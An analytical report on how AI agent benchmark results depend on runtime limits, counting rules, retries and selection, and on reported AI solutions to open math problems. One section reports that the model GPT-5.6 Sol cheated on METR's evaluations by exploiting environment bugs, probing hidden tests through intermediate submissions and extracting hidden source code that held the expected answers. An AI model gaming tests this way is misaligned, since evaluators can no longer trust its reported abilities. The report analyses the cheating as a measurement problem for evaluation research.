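In another stage, agents had to locate points such as the legs and wings, and were given labelled examples and a target error. GPT-5.4 failed all three runs in Terminus 2, where it stopped after an average of 12 minutes, and passed all three in Codex, where it took an hour. Claude Opus 4.6 spent nearly four hours in either harness and scored about the same as GPT-5.4 in Codex. Twelve minutes was probably too short, but the extra three hours beyond the first made little difference.

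Agents also spent less time on the whole analysis than on its seven stages separately.

| Mean runtime | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven separate stages, added up | 8.1 h | 2.4 h |
| Whole analysis, with instructions for every stage | 5.0 h | 1.0 h |
| Whole analysis, with only the final goal | 7.1 h | 0.6 h |

Claude Code sometimes worked on several stages at once, which saves clock time. Codex ran its long stages one after another, so its shorter runtime must have another explanation. Horstmann and colleagues found that the agents built simpler solutions when they had to do everything in one run. Codex, for example, left out a training step that it had used every time it worked on locating body points separately, and it then failed that stage in all three runs with full instructions. Each average comes from only three runs, and the runs vary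 a lot, especially for Claude Code.

Sometimes agents stopped a job because they misjudged how long it had been running. In one case, Claude Code started training a model in the background and later listed the running processes. The list showed 458 minutes of processor time, summed across all cores. The agent mistook this for elapsed time, concluded that training had been running for 7.6 hours, and stopped it after 11 minutes.

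The same line of output showed processor use of 4,273%, or about 43 cores, so 458 minutes of processor time corresponded to only about 11 minutes of elapsed time. Horstmann and colleagues found four such mistakes in their 96 runs, with agents overestimating elapsed time by a factor of 13 to 42. These mistakes are one confirmed reason why agents stop jobs early, but they are too rare to explain most of the short runs. Agents would avoid the mistake by asking the system for elapsed time.

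Other faults changed the runtime without the agent deciding to stop. In 2 of 27 Claude Code runs, the agent accidentally shut itself down while trying to stop one of its own scripts. In a Terminus 2 run on the flies' gait, the terminal froze for 82 minutes. The three runs in that group averaged 1.5 hours, so the freeze made up about 30% of their total runtime.

### What runtimes alone can't show

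If a limit stops a run after four hours, the log records four hours even though the run might have lasted longer, so the mean runtime is too low. The median isn't affected as long as fewer than half of the runs reach the limit. In *Morpheus.AI*, Sol's mean runtime would rise by only about four minutes if its four cut-off runs had lasted eight hours each. In *SWE-Marathon*, timeouts made up 29 of the 61 classified failures on one task, so the median runtime of those failures could be close to the limit. A published median should therefore come with the share of runs that the limit cut off.

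Clock time is also a poor measure of how much work an agent did. The 19-day *MirrorCode* run cost about $5.70 per hour, while the 14-hour gotree run cost about $18. The longer run may have used a slower service or a cheaper model, or spent more time waiting for programs to finish. Step counts are hard to compare too, because harnesses define a step differently. In *Into the Unknown*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the longest median runtime but the fewest recorded steps (a median of 261, compared with 4,409 for Kimi-K3).

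Task difficulty is the hardest factor to separate from runtime. Desai and colleagues set longer limits for tasks they expected to be harder, so comparing their two-hour and ten-hour tasks would mix the effects of time and difficulty. Even on a single task, a run may be long because the agent had to repair an early mistake. To measure the effect of extra time, researchers have to vary the time on the same task, as in the experiments on requested durations and enforced limits.

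## Which runs a published score counts

METR (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. METR published all three values in June and doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement.

### Three time horizons from one set of runs

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. On one task, Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness, a basic loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result.

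| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate far outside the suite's reliable range |

The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is nearly six years of full-time human work.

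A simplified example shows how a few runs can move the estimate so far. Suppose an agent solves 95% of one-hour tasks. It also makes ten runs at 16-hour tasks, with four honest successes, two honest failures and four runs in which it cheats. A logistic curve, a common choice for pass/fail data, has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time in hours. Setting p to 50% gives a time horizon of 2^(a/b). With only two task lengths, the curve passes exactly through both success rates.

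| Treatment of the four cheating runs | Success rate at 16 hours | Time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures | 4/10 = 40% | 11 hours |
| Discarded | 4/6 = 67% | 38 hours |
| Successes | 8/10 = 80% | 189 hours |

Two of these horizons are longer than any task in the example, so they depend entirely on the shape of the curve. If the agent had cheated in all ten long runs, discarding them would leave only the one-hour tasks, and the remaining data would not determine how quickly the curve falls. METR had a similar problem with Sol, because discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks.

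Each rule also measures something different. Counting cheating as success measures how often the agent passes by any means. Counting it as failure gives no credit for tasks Sol could have solved honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Discarding the cheating runs assumes that Sol would otherwise have done as well on them as on its remaining runs, which is unlikely if it cheated mostly when stuck.

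The standard rule is the best of the three for comparing models, since METR applies it to every model. But the resulting scores still depend on how much cheating METR detects, because an undetected cheat counts as a success. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so changing either could change a model's time horizon.

The choice of rule affects Sol's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The other two values would put Sol far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR concluded that Sol was probably not significantly beyond the state of the art, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

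Estimates at this length are uncertain even without a dispute over cheating. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's ability.

Other changes to METR's method have had smaller effects. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks and new evaluation software. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, whereas discarding Sol's cheating runs multiplied its estimate by about six. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can test other counting rules.

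### Average, best and consistent results

Even when nobody disputes the grades of individual runs, the score depends on how the evaluator combines them. For SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering programs without their source code, OpenAI reported success rates for a single attempt and for up to four attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* quotes both. The last two rows below apply the formulas for independent attempts.

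| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved in a single attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Solved within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Expected within four if all tasks were equally hard | 96.2% | 99.98% |
| Effective number of attempts | 1.4 | 2.3 |

With extra attempts, Astra solved about 93% of the tasks it had first failed, but Sol solved only 29%. Sol probably has little or no chance on many of the tasks it failed. Astra also did better with one attempt than Sol did with four, so it leads whichever scores are compared. But comparing its four-attempt score of 99.2% with Sol's one-attempt score of 55.9% would overstate Astra's one-attempt lead by about 11 points.

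An evaluator can also require every attempt to succeed. The chance that all k attempts succeed is called pass^k. It is easily confused with pass@k, which rises as k grows, while pass^k falls. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet and report-reading benchmark correctly in all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Its average single-attempt score could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always or never solves each question, to 91%, if all the questions are equally hard for it. Comparing this 62.5% with another model's single-attempt score could therefore seriously underrate Astra.

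*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an older example from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools and deal with users. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, and on 25% in every one of eight attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%. The paper's introduction mislabels the 25% as "pass@8", which is never lower than pass@1.

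A system can also make several attempts in parallel and choose one to submit without seeing the grader's results. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Codex-S scored 44.5% this way, so its 100 samples counted as 1.2 effective attempts, compared with 3.2 when the benchmark's tests were used to choose.

The 44.5% score can reasonably count as the success rate of a single submission, because the user receives one program and needs no answer key. But the system generates 100 programs to arrive at that one, so anyone comparing the score with a single-sample score needs to know the number of samples and how the system chose between them.

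### Tasks missing from one side of a comparison

In OpenAI's launch comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work that gives partial credit. IBTimes UK reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113. The leaderboard had excluded the other nine tasks because Fable's run used a fallback model in them.

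The excluded tasks probably don't change which model is ahead. Engadget reports 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher. If all these figures use the same measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 64.5% and Fable about 59%. The gap would be about 10 points if Fable got zero on the nine excluded tasks, and 2.5 points if it got full marks on them.

Whether to exclude tasks answered by the fallback model depends on what the score is for. Those answers are poor evidence of Fable's own ability, but customers whose tasks trigger the fallback still receive them, so a score for the product should include them. Excluding the tasks could favour Fable if the switch happens mostly on difficult work. The fairest comparison of the two models would use only the 113 tasks that both completed and report the other nine separately.

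The two models also ran at different reasoning settings, with Astra at "xhigh" and Fable at its maximum. OpenAI put Astra's cost per task at about 5% of Fable's, so the same number of attempts would not have cost the same.

Launch announcements sometimes also give the time per task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Longer runs therefore don't explain Astra's higher score. OpenAI took the times from latency simulations, so users may see different wall-clock runtimes.

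### Runs lost to quotas and cutoffs

Missing runs can inflate a score even if nobody chooses to leave them out. Khanal and colleagues found this in a pilot for a study of how often agents succeed on tasks of different lengths. They accessed three of their twelve models through a free service with a daily quota. The quota ran out after the models had finished the short tasks but before they reached the long ones. Leaving out the long tasks raised the models' apparent pass@1 by up to 15%.

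The full study shows how much this kind of gap can matter. It used 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally into four groups by the time a person would need. Ten openly available models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses. In the standard harness, the average success rates were:

| Human time for the task | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
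| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

The average across all four groups is 59.7%. If a quota had stopped every model after the first group, the published average would have been 76.3%, or 68.1% after the second. Running the tasks in random order would have avoided most of this bias, because the quota would then have cut off both short and long tasks.

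Khanal and colleagues argue that a model that can't finish a benchmark because of quotas or unavailable servers is unreliable in the sense they want to measure. The service is unreliable in that sense, but their own study suggests that the model isn't. GLM-4.5 Air was one of the three models that ran out of quota, but in the full study, with paid access, the final set of models had no infrastructure failures.

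The paper recommends reporting a completion rate, the share of planned runs that end without an infrastructure error. Its own study planned 23,760 runs and reports 23,392, or 98.5%. The paper describes the 23,392 as what remained "after deduplication", but removing duplicates from a complete set would have left all 23,760. The 368 missing runs can change the average over the whole study by at most about 1.5 percentage points, but they could change a particular model's average more if most of them came from that model.

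The pilot's numbers need a similar correction. Khanal and colleagues excluded 46 quota failures from 1,368 runs and describe the remaining 1,322 as coming from nine paid models. But nine models running 19 tasks three times in each of two harnesses would produce only 1,026 runs. The other 296 match the number of runs the three free models would have completed before their quota ran out, so the total appears to include those runs even though the results tables don't.

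To control costs in the full study, the harness also stopped a run after 120,000 input tokens, or when the agent made the same tool call three times within six steps. The second rule stops agents that are stuck, but it could also stop one checking whether a long job has finished. If the token limit counts input across all steps, it is very low. The caps in McFadyen and colleagues' experiments counted input that way and were about 40 to 250 times higher. Some of the decline on longer tasks may therefore come from the cutoffs, which are part of the test and not infrastructure failures.

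### How much repeated runs differ

A benchmark score changes somewhat each time the same agent repeats the same tasks. If the agent has a chance pᵢ of success on task i, the standard deviation of the score from one run at each of N tasks is

√[p₁(1 − p₁) + … + p_N(1 − p_N)] / N.

With 100 tasks, the standard deviation of a single-run score across repeated runs is 5 percentage points if the agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, and zero if its result on each task never changes. If the agent has a 50% chance on a third of the tasks and its results on the rest never change, the standard deviation is 2.9 points. Averaging three independent runs per task reduces that to 1.7 points.

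In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal and colleagues report two sets of pass@1 figures for the same models, task lengths and harness. One set appears to use a single outcome per task, because each percentage corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 99 tasks. The other set probably averages all three runs. Corresponding figures differ by about 2 percentage points on average and by more than 5 in one case.

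These small differences affect one of the paper's main conclusions. Khanal and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 Air falls from first place on the shortest tasks to fourth on the longest and cite this as evidence that short tasks are a poor guide to reliability.

| Success rate on the shortest tasks | One outcome per task | Other published figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 91% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 95% |
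| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 93% |

In the second set of figures, GLM-4.5 Air ranks fourth on both the shortest and the longest tasks, so its rank doesn't fall. Its success rate does drop from 91% to 69%, more than the rates of the other three models, and its drop is also the largest of the four in the first set. Neither set supports the paper's other example, that Llama 3.3 70B rises from fifth place to third or fourth, because it ranks sixth or seventh on the longest tasks in both.

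*Beyond pass@1* also introduces a "variance amplification factor", which is the variance in success across longer tasks divided by the variance across shorter ones. It does not measure differences between repeated runs. For pass/fail results, the variance across tasks depends mostly on the average success rate p, because the variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p). GLM-4.5 Air succeeded on 90.7% of the shorter tasks and 72.7% of the longer ones. These two averages alone give a factor of 2.35, close to the published value of 2.37.

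The same calculation separates the four models with high factors from the six with low ones. A high factor mainly means that a model's success rate fell from above 90% to a level closer to 50%, though Khanal and colleagues call it a sign of capability. Researchers would need to compare the repeated runs on each task to find out whether long tasks make an agent less predictable.

The success rate on a single long task is much less certain than a benchmark average. If an agent succeeds in three of ten attempts at a task like UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, the 95% interval for its success rate is about 11% to 60% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for small counts. Another agent that succeeded six times out of ten might be no better. Still, reporting "3 of 10" is far more informative than reporting only that the agent completed the attack.

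### Deciding which failures to rerun

Rerunning a task after a server outage is fair, because the agent didn't cause the failure. But evaluators often decide what counts as a fault after they know the result, and they have less reason to investigate a success than a failure. They may therefore discard a failed run because of a slow connection but keep a successful run that had the same problem.

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time under normal conditions. In 100 runs, 90 go normally and produce 45 successes, while the other 10 have a slow connection and produce 3.

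| Runs counted | Calculation | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All runs | 48/100 | 48% |
| Only runs without a slow connection | 45/90 | 50% |
| All except failed runs with a slow connection | 48/93 | 52% |

The second rule gives the agent's success rate under normal conditions. The third gives a higher rate because it removes seven affected failures but keeps three affected successes. The extra two points are enough to reverse a close ranking if another evaluator applies the second rule to a competing model.

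Some failures, like the out-of-memory crashes in Anthropic's experiments, also have more than one cause. METR's decision about cheating raises the same problem, since Sol could exploit a bug only because the environment contained one. An evaluator who sees this as a broken task might fix the bug and rerun the task, while one who sees it as the agent's choice would record a failure.

Deciding which runs will count before the runs begin prevents some of this bias. *Morpheus.AI* set a rule in advance, under which a provider failure led to a rerun and a timeout didn't. Such a rule should use information that the harness records whatever the score, such as a provider error code, and should apply to successful runs too. Someone who doesn't know the scores can then decide unclear cases.

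If researchers published the excluded runs, readers could check how much excluding them affected the score. For a pass/fail benchmark, readers could count every excluded run first as a failure and then as a success. If 5 of 100 planned runs are missing and 48 of the other 95 succeeded, the success rate for all 100 would have been between 48% and 53%. If a study excluded as large a share of attempts as *AgentTime* did, the range would be too wide to be useful unless the researchers also published the reasons the runs stopped.

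## Published claims to have solved open mathematical problems

OpenAI published its proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture and the prompt that led to it, but neither document gives the number of runs that came before the successful one. Without that number, readers can't estimate the model's success rate or the full cost of a solution.

### An eight-hour minimum and a one-hour run

The cycle double cover conjecture says that every network without a bridge (a link whose removal would disconnect part of the network) has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. The proof in OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* is about two pages long. OpenAI credits the proof entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and the write-up to Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol.

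OpenAI's prompt allowed the model up to 64 agents at a time. A lead agent was to send them out in rounds, keep several approaches going and have some agents check every candidate proof for errors. The model was to work for at least eight hours before "returning or giving up". According to The Decoder, the run that finished in under an hour used 64 subagents in parallel.

If the instruction about returning is read literally, the model ignored it by returning with a proof. That would be unusual for Sol, which rarely stopped early in *AgentTime*, though few of those tasks had such a clear end point.

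It is more natural to read the eight hours as a minimum that lapses once the model has a proof, and the prompt's stopping condition supports this. OpenAI told the model to return only with a complete proof that had survived an audit, and not to return just because its approaches had failed. The eight-hour sentence comes right after this, so its purpose was probably to stop the model from giving up. (The wording isn't airtight, since "return only when" adds a condition and doesn't cancel the other one.)

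OpenAI may have meant "at least 8 hours" as little more than "keep trying", rather than as a measured time. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland describes most of the prompt as scaffolding to make the model put in the effort. The successful run can't show whether the minimum was real, because it would have ended early either way. A failed run could show this, depending on whether it stopped after three hours or went on for eight.

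The instruction can also be read as a count of agent-hours. The run used almost 64 agent-hours if all 64 agents worked throughout, but agents launched in rounds may have been idle for part of the hour, so the total could be lower. An average of just over eight active agents would have been enough to reach eight agent-hours. But nothing in the prompt refers to the agents' combined time, so OpenAI probably didn't mean it this way.

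OpenAI's prompt document doesn't mention earlier runs or earlier versions of the prompt. Some of the wording suggests that OpenAI adapted the prompt from one for other problems. For example, the conjecture appears under the heading "Current task statement", and OpenAI forbids searching for a solution to "this exact conjecture or benchmark". Other parts are specific to this conjecture, such as a list of errors that a false proof might contain. The list may have come from the mathematical literature or from the model's own failed proofs.

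OpenAI also told the model to assume that the conjecture is true and has a complete proof. If OpenAI made other runs that assumed a counterexample, those would count as attempts too. The existence of such runs is speculation, but OpenAI could easily confirm or deny it.

Even if there were no earlier runs, the agents may have produced many failed proofs during the hour, since the lead agent was meant to keep launching new rounds until a proof survived. Running the published prompt ten more times would give a rough success rate, ideally with the original model, because the proof may be in later models' training data.

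### Ten results for about $2,000

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, on subjects from sphere packing to quantum games. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives $2,000 as the price, at GPT-5.6 Sol rates, of the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems". The figure therefore covers all ten results, at about $200 each. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, instead puts the cost at less than $2,000 for each result.

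Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* also gives the total cost as $2,000. It reports that OpenAI changed its announcement after mathematicians objected to a claim about the lack of earlier progress. The sentence about cost seems to have stayed the same, since Zvi quotes it in identical words in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

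The $2,000 covers only finding the solutions. OpenAI describes writing the manuscripts and translating them into Lean as a later step. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI doesn't say whether the total includes failed attempts at the same ten problems, but the total almost certainly excludes attempts at problems that Astra never solved.

Willison noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them. Zvi quoted a partial answer from Noam Brown of OpenAI, who confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success. Brown said it hadn't spent much on each problem, but he didn't say how many it had tried.

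A comment on the newsletter Understanding AI guesses that Astra solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI tried. At 5%, OpenAI would have tried 200 conjectures to get ten results. If each attempt cost $200, the total would be $40,000, or $4,000 per result. At 1%, it would have tried 1,000 conjectures, at $20,000 per result. Failed attempts could easily cost more than successful ones, because a model that finds a proof can stop. These figures rest on a guess, but getting ten such results could cost far more than $2,000.

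### About 4,000 problems and 722 manuscripts

In October, OpenAI disclosed that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to a newer internal model and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family represents one solved problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems.

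The real rate could be higher, because International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only results it considered significant enough. It could also be lower, because some proofs may be wrong. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version. With one main result per family, that is about 156 computer-checked results, or 4% of the problems posed.

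OpenAI said the average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. This is an amount of computation, not a measured runtime, and it appears to cover only the published results. At that average, 372 families would total about 1,100 hours. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per family.

The average also doesn't apply to some of the most prominent results, because work on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge Conjecture didn't follow the usual procedure. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI put millions of dollars of computing into the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's spending per problem has therefore ranged from hundreds of dollars to perhaps millions.

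Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says the released material includes compute estimates and statistics on attempted problems. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI left out the prompts and the compute times for individual problems. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* does quote one instruction from the prompt, which is to resolve each problem fully even if it is "open".

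According to Engadget, OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI could still have posed the same problem several times, since the statement describes only the run that produced each paper. Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

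Google DeepMind has published success rates for AI on open problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes two DeepMind projects on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In one, researchers examined 700 conjectures, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In the other, an agent resolved 9 of 353 problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If "a few hundred" means $300, the total cost of all 353 attempts was almost $12,000 per resolved problem.

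Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that some of the 353 formal statements the agent worked on were parts or variants of the same problem. The nine statements it resolved belonged to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved.

A benchmark run by Epoch AI addresses what Terence Tao called a reporting bias in published solutions to open problems: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, chose 68 open conjectures in advance for their interest and difficulty. Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. They had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so a model that found a correct argument but couldn't formalise it scored nothing.

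A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) separately reports further attempts by Astra with larger budgets and varied set-ups.

| | Official run | All attempts with Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts per conjecture | 1 | Mostly 2–6 |
| Conjectures resolved | 2 of 68 (2.9%) | 5 of 68 (7.4%) |
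| Reported spending | Roughly $20,000 | Over $220,000 |
| Spending per resolved conjecture | About $10,000 | Over $44,000 |

Two and a half times as many conjectures were resolved with eleven times the spending. However, Epoch AI was not trying to resolve as many as possible for the money, and some of the extra attempts were on conjectures that Astra had already resolved.

The factor of eleven may also be too high. Astra had no published prices during the run, so the harness calculated its spending at Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. At Astra's actual prices, attempts that reached the $300 limit had spent $545 to $572. With 65 such attempts, the official run cost about $36,000 to $38,000. The reported $20,000 is probably what it would have cost if every attempt had stopped at $300 in actual spending. If the $220,000 is at actual prices, the extra attempts raised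 the spending about sixfold.

The same mistake explains why the official score is 2 and not 3. Astra disproved problem 1 in the official run for $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom excluded this result because it cost more than $300. They acknowledge that Astra might have worked differently if it had known its true budget. When it had spent $300, its budget tool still showed about $140 left. (The correction also affects OpenAI's ten results. At Astra's later prices, the $2,000 would be about $3,600 to $4,000, assuming a similar mix of tokens.)

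Adamczewski and Bloom list the cost and working time of every successful attempt.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47–271 | 5–19 h |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154–249 | 8–17 h |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 h and 84 h |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 h |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 h |

The cheapest successful attempts on each of the five problems cost $1,586 in total. If Epoch AI had published only those attempts, it could have announced solutions to five important open problems for about $320 each, close to OpenAI's $200 per result. The five solutions actually cost almost 140 times as much as those attempts alone. The ratio for OpenAI's results could be very different, because OpenAI chose its problems in another way and didn't require a Lean proof before counting a solution.

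The working times also show that the budget was a tighter limit than the 72 hours allowed. Most successful attempts cost around $15 per hour, so $300 paid for about 20 hours. Even with the larger budget it got by mistake, Astra would typically have run out of money in less than 40 hours, so it would be wrong to describe these as 72-hour attempts.

The repeated attempts also make the comparison between models more convincing. Two successes against none is weak evidence by itself, because if Astra and Sol were equally good and resolved two conjectures between them, the same model would resolve both about half the time. But Astra resolved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, each time for less than $300. If Sol had even an 80% chance of resolving each problem, it would fail on both only 4% of the time. So Astra is probably better at these two problems, although some of the repeats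 used different agent set-ups.

Astra's reliability on the other problems is much less certain. One success in three attempts is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 6% to 79%, by Wilson's method. Another 56 conjectures had two to five completed attempts each, 172 in total, and none succeeded. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded attempts ended by infrastructure failures and don't say how many.

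### Human help and selection in First Proof

First Proof is a challenge of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they had not yet published. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI estimated that at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct. It was fairly open about how it got them but did not report runtimes or the number of attempts.

OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify some of its proofs. They also had the model and ChatGPT exchange messages to check and format the proofs. For some problems they submitted "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment".

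If "a few" meant three attempts per problem, a model with a 20% chance of success per attempt could be expected to solve about five of ten problems, assuming the staff could always tell whether a proof was correct. But OpenAI first thought its proof of problem 2 was probably correct and later concluded that it was wrong.

The model was also still in training. It solved problems 9 and 10 first, then problem 6, and problem 4 two days later. The five solutions therefore came from several versions, and perhaps no single version could have solved all five with one attempt at each. It is unclear which version the "five out of ten" success rate describes.

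The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the rules didn't allow any human mathematical input. It quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling the work a one-week "side-sprint" whose methodology "leaves a lot to be desired". The organisers had tested publicly available models themselves, and these produced correct proofs for only two of the ten problems. Comparing those two with OpenAI's five wouldn't separate the effect of a better model from the effects of retries, hints and selection.

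Nobody can fully reconstruct the number of attempts because the researchers didn't keep clear records of the transcripts, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. OpenAI later added example prompts, but these only simulate what the staff had typed. It also described a way to get similar results without human help, which it had tested on one proof.

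### What a correct proof settles

A correct proof is valid however many attempts came before it, so attempt counts arguably don't matter for the mathematics. Mathematicians rarely publish their own failed attempts either. Epoch AI gives a similar reason for publishing its unsystematic attempts, saying that a solution to one of these problems is interesting "however it was obtained". Anyone with the right training can read and check the two-page claimed proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture.

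The argument works only after somebody has checked the proof. Until then, the number of problems tried affects how likely the proof is to be right. Suppose a model produces a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the problems it can't solve. If it can solve 400 of 4,000 problems, 36 of its 436 proofs will be wrong. If it can solve only 40, about half of its roughly 80 proofs will be wrong. A Lean proof largely removes this risk, as long as the formal statement matches the original conjecture.

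Checking a proof reveals little about how quickly the model can produce one. The successful run on the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture took "just under an hour". Suppose one run in five succeeds after an hour and the rest fail after eight. Getting a proof by making one run at a time would then take 33 hours on average. Starting many runs at once could produce a proof in about an hour, but would use many times the agent-hours of the successful run. Without the number of runs, readers can't tell whether the model is usually fast or OpenAI made enough attempts to get a fast run.

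Comparing models also requires knowing where they failed. According to Zvi, after OpenAI announced its ten results, Levent Alpöge gave the same problems to Anthropic's Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and reported solutions to five within 24 hours. Some commentators took this as evidence that Astra was no great advance. Zvi replied that Fable had an advantage because the problems were already known to be solvable by an AI, and he criticised OpenAI for not testing Sol on them as a control.

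Fable solved five of the ten listed problems, but this doesn't show how it compares with Astra, because the list contains only problems that Astra had solved. Suppose OpenAI tried 200 problems. Fable might solve five of the other 190, which would give both models a total of ten, or it might solve none of them, and Astra would have solved twice as many. Testing Fable on the remaining problems would distinguish the two cases, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

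Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of its 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. OpenAI's newer model may well be several times better than Astra, but comparing this count with Astra's official score of 2 doesn't establish that. Astra's score comes from one attempt per problem with a $300 limit, and OpenAI hasn't said how many attempts or how much computing its newer model needed for each problem it solved. Epoch AI keeps the outside solutions separate from its own runs and doesn't count them toward any model's score.

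## What papers disclose and what a comparable report would state

Even well-known papers on agent benchmarks leave out how long the agents ran and what the runs cost. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, examined eight such papers and found that none gave a token count, a dollar amount or a time in hours for its runs.

### Two audits of benchmark papers

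Moghadasi and Ghaderi found two reports of SWE-bench Verified scores that differed by about ten points, although both named the same model. After reading them, they knew that the reports used different harnesses but still couldn't decide which score to cite. They then examined twelve papers that introduced benchmarks, of which eight test agents and four are older tests that need no agent, such as the multiple-choice test MMLU. They rated each paper on five fields, giving 0 for missing information, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 1 for full disclosure.

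| Field | What it covers | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark identity | Version, tasks used, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Software, prompt, tools, stopping rule, environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling, date, number of passes | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, dollars or wall-clock time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Counts by category, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
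| Average | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

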